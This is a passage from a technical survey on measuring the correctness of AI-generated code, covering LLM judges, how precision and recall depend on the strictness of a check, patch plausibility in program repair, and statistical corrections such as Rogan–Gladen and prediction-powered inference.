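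Newer models still accept many wrong programs when the faults are subtle. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the 90 Django patches. The models could access the project's code and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, a setting that makes it work longer, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, for a kappa of about 0.44. None of the other eight combinations of model and effort accepted fewer wrong patches. The task is much harder than the one Crupi and colleagues set, because every wrong patch had already passed the benchmark's tests.

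Some of the 25 may not be mistakes. Shen and colleagues had another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 read the failing tests, and it classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing tests for behaviour that the problem description did not require. A reviewer that follows the description would be right to accept these patches. Nobody has checked this classification by hand, so the reviewers' true error rate remains unclear.

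Model judges do better when they have evidence to compare the code with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge decided whether a reported flaw matched a known vulnerability. It agreed with two security experts, who had not seen its decisions, on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools that find flaws in code, the judge agreed with the majority of three people on 92.7% of 600 specific yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.85. These questions are easier than deciding whether a program is correct without a reference, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a model would do that.

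For subjective criteria, it is hard to choose a fair human baseline for LLM judges. Some judges seem to outperform people on the items that people dispute most, because the judge's score is closer to the human median than the raters' scores are to one another. He et al. made the comparison fairer by holding out one person at a time and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies then scored below the human baseline overall. On disputed code summaries, a person in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo, which suggests that the advantage came from how the researchers had selected the items. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

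## How strictness changes precision and recall

Programs, people and language models often judge the same code differently, so precision and recall depend on the judge and how strict it is. A stricter criterion lowers a model's precision when evaluators use it to score the model's outputs, but usually raises precision when they use it to discard bad outputs before a user receives them. Researchers use the word "precision" for both figures, and also for how well a check tells right code from wrong.

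The following example covers all three uses. Suppose 100 librarians each send a request to a language model. The model returns a query for 90 of them and times out on the other 10. Of the 90 queries, 81 parse, 54 run without an error and 36 do what the librarian asked. Every correct query runs, and every query that runs also parses.

### Scoring a model's outputs

A scoring rule determines which outputs count as hits. Precision is the number of hits divided by the 90 queries the model wrote, and recall is the number of hits divided by the 100 requests.

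| What counts as a hit | Hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query parses | 81 | 90% | 81% |
| The query runs | 54 | 60% | 54% |
| The query does what was asked | 36 | 40% | 36% |

Every row uses the same queries, so a stricter rule removes hits but leaves the denominators at 90 and 100. Precision and recall therefore fall by the same proportion.

If every output that passes criterion B also passes criterion A, replacing A with B cannot raise precision or recall, as long as the outputs and denominators stay the same. This guarantee does not hold if the model sees the stricter check's error messages and tries again, because the outputs change. It also does not hold when each criterion accepts some outputs that the other rejects, as with running without an error and resembling a reference answer.

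*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used stronger tests to rescore the patches that 30 coding agents had submitted for the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for the code that each fix affects. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed these tests, and added tests to reject them. One problem is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, but the original tests didn't include a number, so 25 faulty patches passed. In total, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed (19.8%), and the agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average.

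Some of the rejected patches may be correct. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies relevant to judging program repairs. They note that in 53 of the 500 problems, Yu's team found new tests tied to incidental details of the reference fix, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. Any such test that the team overlooked would still reject correct patches.

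### Filtering outputs before delivery

A system can also check each output and deliver only the ones that pass. A query still counts as correct only if it does what the librarian asked. Precision is the share of delivered queries that are correct, and recall is the share of the 100 requests that get a correct query.

| Filter | Delivered | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
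| None | 90 | 36 | 54 | 40% | 36% |
| Must parse | 81 | 36 | 45 | 44% | 36% |
| Must run | 54 | 36 | 18 | 67% | 36% |
| Must run and pass extra tests | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90% | 27% |

The extra tests in the last row are hypothetical. They reject 15 of the 18 wrong queries that run, but also 9 correct ones, for instance because the tests require the names in alphabetical order.

A filter cannot raise recall, because it adds no queries. Recall stays at 36% until the filter rejects a right query. Precision can move either way. If a filter rejects x of the R right outputs and y of the W wrong ones, then

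```
(R − x) / (R + W − x − y)  >  R / (R + W)

exactly when   x / (x + y)  <  R / (R + W)
```

Precision therefore rises only if a smaller share of the rejected outputs is right than of all the outputs before filtering. The extra tests raise precision because 9 of the 24 queries they reject (38%) are right, compared with 67% of all the queries that run. The parser in the library example would have lowered precision from 33% to 25% if used as a filter, because one of the two outputs it rejected on the raw text, the fenced query, was right.

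Whether higher precision is worth the lost answers depends on how much trouble a wrong one causes. If the filter only requires queries to run, the librarians read 1.5 queries for each right one. The extra tests reduce this to 1.1, but nine librarians who would have received a right query receive nothing. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) argues for precision, even at the risk of losing some correct patches, because a developer who has to examine many wrong patches may be no better off than one who repairs the fault by hand.

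Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used generated tests to filter AI-written patches. The filter had a precision of 47.8% and a recall of 20%, so it discarded four in five of the patches that would have passed the benchmark.

Filtering can raise recall when the system has more than one candidate for each request, because the next candidate replaces a rejected one. The audit describes an experiment with ten repair tools that each return a ranked list of patches for a bug. Without a filter, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 combinations of tool and bug. A filter called PATCH-SIM lowered this to 127, while a newer one called PRISM raised it to 185. PATCH-SIM is based on the assumption that a good patch changes little about how the program executes tests it already passed, so it penalises legitimate restructuring.

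Rejecting many wrong patches does not guarantee more correct repairs. Another filter in the audit, which looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but when its developers added it to a repair system, the system correctly repaired only one more bug.

### Measuring the check itself

Evaluators may also want to know how well a check distinguishes right code from wrong, regardless of the model's ability. They then exclude the ten requests without an answer, because the check had nothing to examine. This leaves 90 queries, of which 36 are right and 54 wrong.

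| Check | Right queries accepted | Wrong queries rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 36 of 36 | 9 of 54 | 44% | 100% |
| Runs | 36 of 36 | 36 of 54 | 67% | 100% |
| Runs and passes extra tests | 27 of 36 | 51 of 54 | 90% | 75% |

A stricter check never accepts more right queries, so its recall can only fall or stay the same. As with a filter, its precision rises if it removes a larger share of the accepted wrong queries than of the accepted right ones. The parser's recall of 100% is not much of an achievement, since a program that accepted every query would also have a recall of 100%, with a precision of 40%.

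The precision figures match those of the filter, but the recall figures differ because the denominator is now the 36 right queries instead of the 100 requests. The two are related:

```
recall of the filtered system = correctness rate × recall of the check
                        27%   =       36%        ×       75%
```

Precision depends on the proportion of correct outputs as well as on the check. Suppose a better model writes 72 correct queries and 18 wrong ones, and the parser still rejects one wrong query in six. The parser accepts all 72 correct queries and 15 wrong ones, so its precision is 83% instead of 44%.

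The precision reported for the patch filter PATCH-SIM varies largely because the share of correct patches differs between studies. Its original evaluation had 29 correct patches and 110 wrong ones. The filter rejected 62 of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones, which raised precision from 21% to 38%. A later study had 10 correct patches and 493 wrong ones that the tool could process. The filter rejected 210 wrong patches and 3 correct ones, so precision rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%. PATCH-SIM performed worse on the new patches, but even with its original error rates, its precision would have been only about 4%, because wrong patches were so much more common.

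Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even more sensitive to the mix of correct and incorrect patches. In one collection in the audit, people labelled 83 of the 1,988 patches that passed their tests as correct. A judge that rejected every patch would be right 95.8% of the time but find none of the correct ones.

Exact comparison with a reference can reject correct code, unlike a parser, whose weakness is accepting incorrect code. *Less Is More* (2026) reports both exact matches and matching results for queries that search a graph representation of source code. With one method, 26.7% of Qwen 72B's queries were identical to the reference, and 43.3% returned the same result. Identical queries return identical results, so exact match has 100% precision in detecting queries with the right result, but its recall is only 62% (26.7/43.3).

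Precision and recall can be measured against test results instead of the user's intent. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) evaluates automatic judges of Bash commands and treats execution test results as the truth. If a judge has a precision of 90% in such a study, 90% of the commands it accepts pass the tests. If the tests are weak, a smaller share of the accepted commands do what the user wanted.

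### Scoring a diagram element by element

A generated class diagram is usually partly right, so evaluators often compare it with a reference diagram element by element. Many studies in the review by Rahmanian and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for individual elements. These scores depend on what counts as a match.

Suppose the reference diagram for the library has four classes: `Member`, `Book`, `Author` and `Loan`. A language model produces five: `Reader`, `Book`, `Author`, `OverdueLoan` and `Fine`. `Reader` is another name for `Member`, `OverdueLoan` covers only some loans, and `Fine` has no counterpart.

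| What counts as a match | Points | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/4 = 50% | 44% |
| Same name or same meaning | 3 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% | 67% |
| The same, with half a point for a partial match | 3.5 | 3.5/5 = 70% | 3.5/4 = 88% | 78% |

As with whole queries, the stricter rule lowers both figures because the numbers of classes stay at five and four.

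Human graders often use the most lenient of these rules. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (Seibert, 2026) reuses expert grades that give one point for a direct or equivalent match, half a point for a partial match and none for an element without a counterpart. The experts summed the points separately for the generated and the reference elements, then divided each sum by the number of elements on that side. The two sums can differ, for example if a generated diagram merges two reference classes into one and both reference classes receive credit.

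Seibert ran five automatic metrics on 39 pairs of generated and reference diagrams and compared their scores with the experts' F1. These are the results for relationships between classes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the metric compares | Average distance from the experts | Size of the average bias | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, with tolerance for spelling | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
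| Edits needed to turn one graph into the other | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Largest shared part of the two graphs | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of the words in names | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Similarity of the surrounding structure | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The name-based metric was often too strict. For a medical laboratory, the reference diagram has a class `TestType`, while the generated diagram stores the same information in an attribute of `Test`. The experts accepted this as equivalent, but the metric counted the class as missing. The metric based on similar words was too lenient about relationships. It counted a relationship as present whenever the diagram contained both classes involved, even if nothing connected them.

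The metric that looks for the largest shared part agrees with the experts on average because its errors cancel out over the 39 pairs. Its correlation with them is close to zero, so it is useless for deciding which of two diagrams has the better relationships. The word-based metric scores far too high but ranks the diagrams best, and Seibert suggests correcting its scores with a linear formula. No metric was best on every measure. The strongest correlation for any kind of element was 0.65, for attributes.

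The experts' grades also have limits, because a small panel produced them and gave credit for equivalent meaning. If other software expects a class named exactly `Member`, the name-based rule is better and the experts are too lenient.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements*, automatically matched generated models to references by meaning. They had 17 language models write 151 models of engineered systems in SysML. GPT-4.1 then split each generated model and its reference into small claims, such as that a vehicle has a mass. The benchmark reports precision over the generated claims and recall over the reference claims.

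| Language model | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 46% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 58% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 60% | 53% |

These models are old by now, but the table shows that which model is best depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 has the highest precision of the four, DeepSeek R1 the highest recall and Qwen3-32B the highest F1. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own phrasing. The F1 scores for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B equal the harmonic mean of the precision and recall shown, but those for Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek R1 do not. Their harmonic means would be 62% and 59%, which would put Claude 3 Opus level with Qwen3-32B on F1.

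Jin and colleagues also gave the models SysML's grammar in the prompt. Claude 3's score on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference, rose from 2.6% to 10.2%, but its precision fell from 70% to 57%. They explain that the model added optional constructs to satisfy the grammar. An evaluator who used only BLEU would have missed the fall in precision.

### Passing patches and correct patches

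Researchers in program repair faced the same problem before language models wrote much code. Their systems change a faulty program until it passes its test suite. For several years, the researchers counted a bug as fixed once the changed program passed.

GenProg, the best-known system, deletes, inserts and replaces statements in search of a version that passes. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, and found that most were wrong. Qi (2015), a master's thesis with the same title, gives the number of defects at each stage:

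| System | Reported as fixed | At least one patch passes the tests | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes did not even pass the tests. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only whether it ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", so the systems' developers were unknowingly checking these programs only for crashes.

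Many of the remaining patches passed because the tests did not cover what the patch had removed. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and some deletions introduced security holes. Qi also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and additional tests that exposed the faulty patches. GenProg then found no patches, so the stricter tests had eliminated the incorrect patches without enabling the search to find correct ones.

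In a second manual review from the same year, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2015) read 84 Java patches that had passed all their tests. They judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and lacked the specialist knowledge to decide on the other 12. Precision is 13% if the undecided patches count as incorrect, 15% if they are excluded and 27% if they count as correct.

After these reviews, researchers began to count plausible (test-passing) patches separately from patches that a person had confirmed as correct. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair*, define precision as the share of plausibly fixed defects whose first plausible patch is correct. Their system ACS produced plausible patches for 23 of 224 defects, and 17 were correct, which gives a precision of 73.9% and a recall of 7.6%. They considered the precision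 worth the low recall and cited an experiment in which developers who received poor patches did worse than developers who received none.

Xiong and colleagues give GenProg's precision as 4%, or 2 correct fixes out of 55 reported. Only 18 of those 55 were plausible, so under their own definition precision should be 2 out of 18, or 11%. Recall has a similar problem. Qi found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program does, so failing to "fix" them arguably shouldn't lower a system's recall.

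Later studies refined the categories. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) sorts patches into those that do not compile, those that compile but fail a test, and those that pass. With correct patches as a final group, these categories closely resemble the progression from code that parses to code that runs to code that does what was asked.

Recent papers still use the two-number convention. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) divides the number of correctly patched bugs by the number of plausibly patched bugs to get precision, and by the number of all bugs to get the repair rate. *PracRepair* (2026), a repair tool built on language models, plausibly patched 332 bugs with GPT-3.5, 275 of them correctly (83%). With GPT-4o, it plausibly patched 413 and correctly patched 333 (81%), repairing many more bugs at almost the same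 precision.

PracRepair counts a bug as correctly fixed if at least one of the patches generated for it is correct, which is a more generous definition than the one Xiong and colleagues used. As with pass@k, the score is higher than a developer's chance of guessing a correct patch from several that pass.

*The Art of Repair* (2025) checked 3,298 passing patches by hand and found 3,167 (96%) to be correct. This percentage counts patches rather than bugs, and an easy bug can contribute many passing patches, so it is not comparable with PracRepair's 83%. It does suggest that passing the tests is much better evidence of correctness for patches by recent language models than it was for GenProg's.

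### How the denominator changes a score

Wu and colleagues' audit compares results from across the field. They coded the studies without an independent coder, so their classifications may contain errors, but the comparisons use counts from the original papers.

Two of these studies measured how well automatically generated tests expose faulty patches. In one, the tests exposed 51 of 189 patches (27%), and in the other, 274 of 381 (72%). These rates are not directly comparable, because the 189 patches included many correct ones, which no test should expose, while all 381 patches in the other study had already been labeled wrong. The studies also differed in their time limits and in who assigned the labels.

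Uncertain verdicts matter even more in PatchDiff, which took 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and compared each patched program with the developers' own version on generated inputs. The behaviour differed for 260 patches. The researchers read 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about 51. The share of incorrect patches in this sample is therefore 29% if the undecided ones count as correct, 85% if they are excluded and 95% if they count as incorrect.

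In another experiment, precision fell while the number of correct patches rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 449 tasks, and generated tests were used to select its patches. Of the 229 patches that passed these tests, 179 also passed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches in response to the generated tests, 251 passed them, and 187 of these also passed the hidden tests. Precision fell from 78% to 75%, but the share of tasks with a correct patch rose from 40% to 42%, so precision alone would make the revisions look harmful.

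The audit also scores generated test suites by a stricter standard. Researchers usually accept a suite if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fix. One configuration met this standard on 59.29% of tasks. When the suite also had to accept every correct patch in a sample and reject every wrong one, the same configuration succeeded on 9.21% of tasks. The second figure depends on the sample size, because each additional patch is another one the suite could misjudge.

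### Reading a published precision or recall

A score means little without its criterion. In the worked example, "90% precision" is both the share of all queries that parse and the share of delivered queries that are right after the strictest filter. A librarian who accepted unfiltered queries because 90% of them parse would find that only 40% were right.

Excluding outputs before scoring can raise a score as much as using a better model would. The clearest case is averaging over only the language models whose code passed a static check, as in the website study by Baber and colleagues. A less obvious case is a conditional score, which covers only outputs that were correct at an earlier step. *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (2026) reports a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.93 for associations, but only for those between classes that the tool had identified correctly.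 Precision for classes was 0.84, so if the extracted associations were spread evenly over the extracted classes, only about 71% of them would join two correct classes, and precision over all associations would be closer to 0.55. The true figure could differ a good deal, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 0.78.

Seibert (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling*, lists the share of diagrams that failed validation beside the F1 scores, and the treatment of these failures could decide the ranking. The tables do not specify whether a failed diagram counts as zero or drops out. These are the F1 scores for relationships on the smaller of the two datasets, which has eight diagrams:

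| Prompting method and model | Failed validation | Reported F1 | F1 if failures had dropped out and now count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage prompt, Kimi K2 | 25.0% | 0.581 | 0.44 |
| Two-stage prompt, GLM-5.1 | 12.5% | 0.576 | 0.50 |
| Single prompt, Kimi K2 | 0% | 0.548 | 0.55 |

The last column reverses the reported order. The benchmark also uses the word-based metric that overestimated relationships by 0.27 in the comparison with experts, so all these scores are probably too high.

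Excluding items distorts scores less when the reason for exclusion doesn't depend on the model's output. Chargeishvili excluded 11 of the 100 FORM instructions from the exact scoring because their reference programs print no result to compare. Counting them as failures for every model would lower the fine-tuned model's score from 18.0% to 16% and the best large model's from 5.6% to 5%, without changing the ranking.

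A stricter criterion can change how models rank because it lowers some scores more than others, as it did for the simulation scripts that Holbrook and colleagues evaluated. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The second-place agent's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and that agent took the lead.

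Small leads are especially easy to overturn. *UTBoost* (2025) describes an earlier round of additional tests, together with a corrected program for reading the test logs. The leading agent had been credited with solving 55% of the 500 problems and the runner-up 54.2%. Seven of the leader's patches and three of the runner-up's were then found to be wrong, which left both with 268 solved problems. The changes altered 24.4% of the positions in that ranking.

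How results are combined can change a ranking even when every individual result stays the same. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test whether agents can make programs run faster. Among submissions that appear in both, the benchmarks ranked 9 of 28 pairs differently. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency outputs with GSO's rule, which gives credit only if a patch reaches the level of the reference solution, reduced that number to 6.

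If neither criterion contains the other, even the direction of the change is unpredictable. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) ranks three small models by how often their repairs compile and by CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference. CodeGen-350M has the highest compile rate (5.45%) and the lowest CodeBLEU (0.463), while DeepSeek-6.7B has the lowest compile rate (3.32%) and the highest CodeBLEU (0.675). The confidence intervals for the compile rates overlap, so that order may be due to chance. Neither measure tests whether a repair removes the vulnerability.

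## Estimating true correctness from a lenient check

An evaluator can usually run a parser on every output but can pay an expert to judge only a few dozen. The parse rate overstates correctness by an unknown amount, and the expert's sample alone gives an imprecise estimate. Researchers in medical testing and surveys have long studied how to combine these two kinds of evidence, and since 2025 several groups have applied their methods to automatic graders of language models.

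### Correcting for an imperfect check

Medical screening has the same problem. Some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of sick people. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) corrects for this using the test's sensitivity and specificity. For a check on code, sensitivity, or recall, is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects.

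The outputs that a check accepts are the correct ones that pass and the wrong ones that slip through:

```
observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

In the example of the 100 librarians, the model wrote 90 queries and 81 of them parsed, an observed rate of 0.90. The parser accepted every correct query, so its sensitivity is 1. It rejected 9 of the 54 wrong ones, so its specificity is 1/6, or about 0.167.

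```
true rate = (0.90 + 0.167 − 1) / (1 + 0.167 − 1) = 0.067 / 0.167 = 0.40
```

This matches the 36 right queries out of 90 because the specificity came from the same 90 queries. In practice, an evaluator estimates the specificity from a separate sample, and small errors in it can change the estimated true rate substantially. A specificity of 0.20 gives a true rate of 0.50, while 0.15 gives 0.33 and 0.10 gives zero. Even if an expert judged 54 wrong queries, the estimate of the parser's specificity would have a standard error of five percentage points.

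The formula can also produce impossible answers. Bristol Vaccine Centre notes in its software documentation that the correction fails when the observed rate is below 1 − specificity or above the sensitivity. For this parser, those limits are 83% and 100%. If only 80% of a new batch parsed, the estimated correctness rate would be −20%.

Statisticians call the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, Youden's J. The smaller it is, the more an error in sensitivity or specificity changes the corrected estimate. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J before trusting a corrected score. The parser's J is 0.17. The execution check rejects two thirds of the wrong queries, so its J is 0.67, and raising its specificity by the same 3.3 points moves the estimate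 only from 40% to 43%. J varies widely among language models used as judges. It was about 0.11 for GPT-4-turbo on Python functions and 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 on Django patches, based on the counts in the studies described earlier.

### Reusing a correction for another model

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can measure a check's errors once and use them to correct the results of every later model. This works even if the share of correct outputs changes, as long as the check's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

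Parsers are unlikely to meet this condition, because models differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. The TypeScript results of Mündler and colleagues illustrate the danger. Gemma 2 2B made 11 syntax errors in 636 programs, and 29.1% of its programs passed the tests, so the parser rejected about 2.4% of its wrong programs. Applying that specificity to three other models gives these estimates:

| Model | Syntax errors in 636 programs | Estimated correctness rate | Passed the tests |
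|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 15 | 3% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 87% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 100% | 79.6% |

Each additional syntax error lowers the estimate by 6.4 points, so one missing bracket matters more than dozens of wrong answers.

Fiedler found the same problem with language models as judges. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison of the two models that used one shared calibration ranked them wrongly with high confidence. In a simulation with a similarly large difference in J, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Evaluators therefore need some expert labels for each model, at least until they have established that the check has similar error rates across models.

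### Auditing the outputs that pass

A simpler method does not require the check's specificity. An expert judges a random sample of the accepted outputs, and the evaluator multiplies the share found correct by the acceptance rate. If the check rejects no correct output, the product estimates the correctness rate among all outputs.

Suppose the model answers 10,000 requests in the same proportions as before. It writes 9,000 queries, of which 8,100 parse and 5,400 run. An expert audits 50 of those that run and finds 33 correct. The estimated share of written queries that are correct is 5,400/9,000 × 33/50, or 39.6%, close to the true 40%.

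The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the truth when someone repeats the sampling. Let a be the acceptance rate, s the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and n the number of audits:

```
standard error = a × √( s × (1 − s) / n )
```

| Where the 50 audits come from | a | s | Standard error | Random audits needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
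| All queries | 100% | 40.0% | 6.9 points | 50 |
| Queries that parse | 90% | 44.4% | 6.3 points | 60 |
| Queries that run | 60% | 66.7% | 4.0 points | 150 |

A 95% interval for the correctness rate extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, or about 14 points for the first design and about 8 for the last.

The last column can be derived from the correctness rate, c. Since s = c/a, the squared standard error is c(a − c)/n with a check and c(1 − c)/n without one. The ratio of the first to the second, (a − c)/(1 − c), is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. For the same standard error, a check therefore reduces the number of audits by the share of wrong outputs it rejects. In the example, the parser saves one audit in six, and the execution check saves two in three.

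For the TypeScript models, the parser rejected at most 4% of the wrong programs, so a parse check would have saved an expert almost no time. Evaluators who want to save expert time should try running the code first.

### Auditing some of the rejects

The method fails if the check rejects correct code, as a parser does with a correct query inside code fences, because the estimate then leaves that code out. Testing for this requires experts to judge some rejected outputs too, which evaluators may be tempted to skip. Similarly, Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical researchers usually confirm the diagnosis only in people who tested positive.

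If an expert examines 30 rejected queries and finds none correct, almost 10% of all rejected queries could still be correct. The parser rejects a tenth of the queries, so treating all its rejects as wrong would underestimate correctness by at most about one percentage point. The execution check rejects 40%, so the underestimate could be nearly four points. An expert should therefore examine more rejects when a check rejects more outputs.

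If the audit does find correct rejects, the evaluator includes them:

```
true rate = a × (share correct among accepted) + (1 − a) × (share correct among rejected)
```

The same weighting works for any number of groups, such as ten bands of a judge's score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, call the result the stratified human mean and recommend starting with audits in proportion to each group's size. For 50 audits and the execution check, that means auditing 30 queries that ran and 20 that did not. Checking the rejects instead of assuming that they are all wrong raises the standard error from 4.0 points to 5.2. With the parser, it rises from 6.3 points to 6.7.

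The weights are essential when an audit deliberately covers every outcome. Zhou and colleagues spread their 20 audited outputs per language across syntax failures, semantic failures and passes where they could. The raw error rate in such a sample would depend as much on the mix of outcomes as on the checker.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, starts from the cheap check's verdicts on all outputs and uses an expert's sample to measure how far off they are. It makes no assumption about which outputs the check rejects. For the 9,000 queries and the execution check, the steps are:

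1. Run every query. The check accepts 60%.
2. Draw 50 queries at random from all 9,000, including those that failed, and have an expert judge them. Suppose 22 are right, or 44%.
3. Count how many of the same 50 the check accepted. Suppose it is 33, or 66%. In the sample, the check overstates correctness by 22 points.
4. Subtract this error from the rate on all queries: 60% − 22 points = 38%.

```
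estimate = check's rate on all outputs
           + (expert's rate on the sample − check's rate on the sample)
```

The random sample has the same average error as the whole set, apart from chance, so the estimate is right on average even if the check is poor. A poor check does make it less precise. The tuned version therefore decides how much weight λ to give the check:

```
estimate = expert's rate on the sample
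           + λ × (check's rate on all outputs − check's rate on the sample)
```

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the check. For a check that only accepts or rejects, the best λ in a large run is the share correct among accepted outputs minus the share correct among rejected ones, which here is 2/3 − 0 = 2/3. The share of queries that run happened to be six points too high in the sample, so the expert's 44% was probably too high as well. The tuned formula lowers it by two thirds of those six points, to 40%.

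These are the standard errors for 50 expert judgements on the large run:

| Method | With the parser | With the execution check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's sample alone | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 6.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Audit of accepted outputs only | 6.3 points | 4.0 points |

With the parser, the untuned formula is worse than ignoring the parser. The tuned version has the same precision as auditing accepted and rejected outputs in proportion, because both use the same information. The last row looks best only because it was calculated under the assumption that every rejected output is wrong.

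Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the untuned formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s, and that the tuned one matches their generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) connects prediction-powered inference to double sampling, in which researchers take an easy measurement on a large sample and a harder one on part of it.

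Mozer also derives a limit on using a single correction to compare models. Suppose the check overstates one model's correctness by 20 points and another's by 30. A single correction estimated from equal numbers of outputs from both subtracts 25 points from each, which leaves the difference between the models wrong by 10 points. Correcting each model separately reduces this error, but collecting more expert labels does not.

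### How many labels the corrections save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the possible saving in expert labels depends on the correlation ρ between the lenient check's verdicts and the true ones. When the lenient check covers a very large number of outputs, n expert labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²). In the librarians' run, ρ is 0.27 for the parser and 0.67 for the execution check, so 50 labels are worth 54 and 90. If a language model serves as the judge and is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can more than double the effective number of labels. This is likely to be the case when evaluating the newest models.

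*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested prediction-powered inference on 568 conversations in which experts had marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour posed a safety risk. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found risks in about 65.5% of the conversations, compared with 52.5% for the experts. Combining its verdicts with 100 expert labels gave confidence intervals as narrow as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The judge's uncorrected verdicts gave even narrower intervals, but these missed the true rate.

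Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chat replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat estimating directly from the same human labels. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the correction to have any advantage. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that the prediction-powered formulas use the labels more efficiently.

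Liu and colleagues tested how much a further correction helps after an evaluator groups outputs by automatic score. With ten groups and human labels for a quarter of the items, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Auditing some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates worse when the judge was confident and people's verdicts varied. Reducing the error for each system also did not always make it easier to pick the best one.

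These studies used chat replies, exam questions, cited answers and safety verdicts, so their savings may not carry over to generated code. The formulas still apply, and an evaluator can use a small first audit to calculate the likely saving.

### What to report

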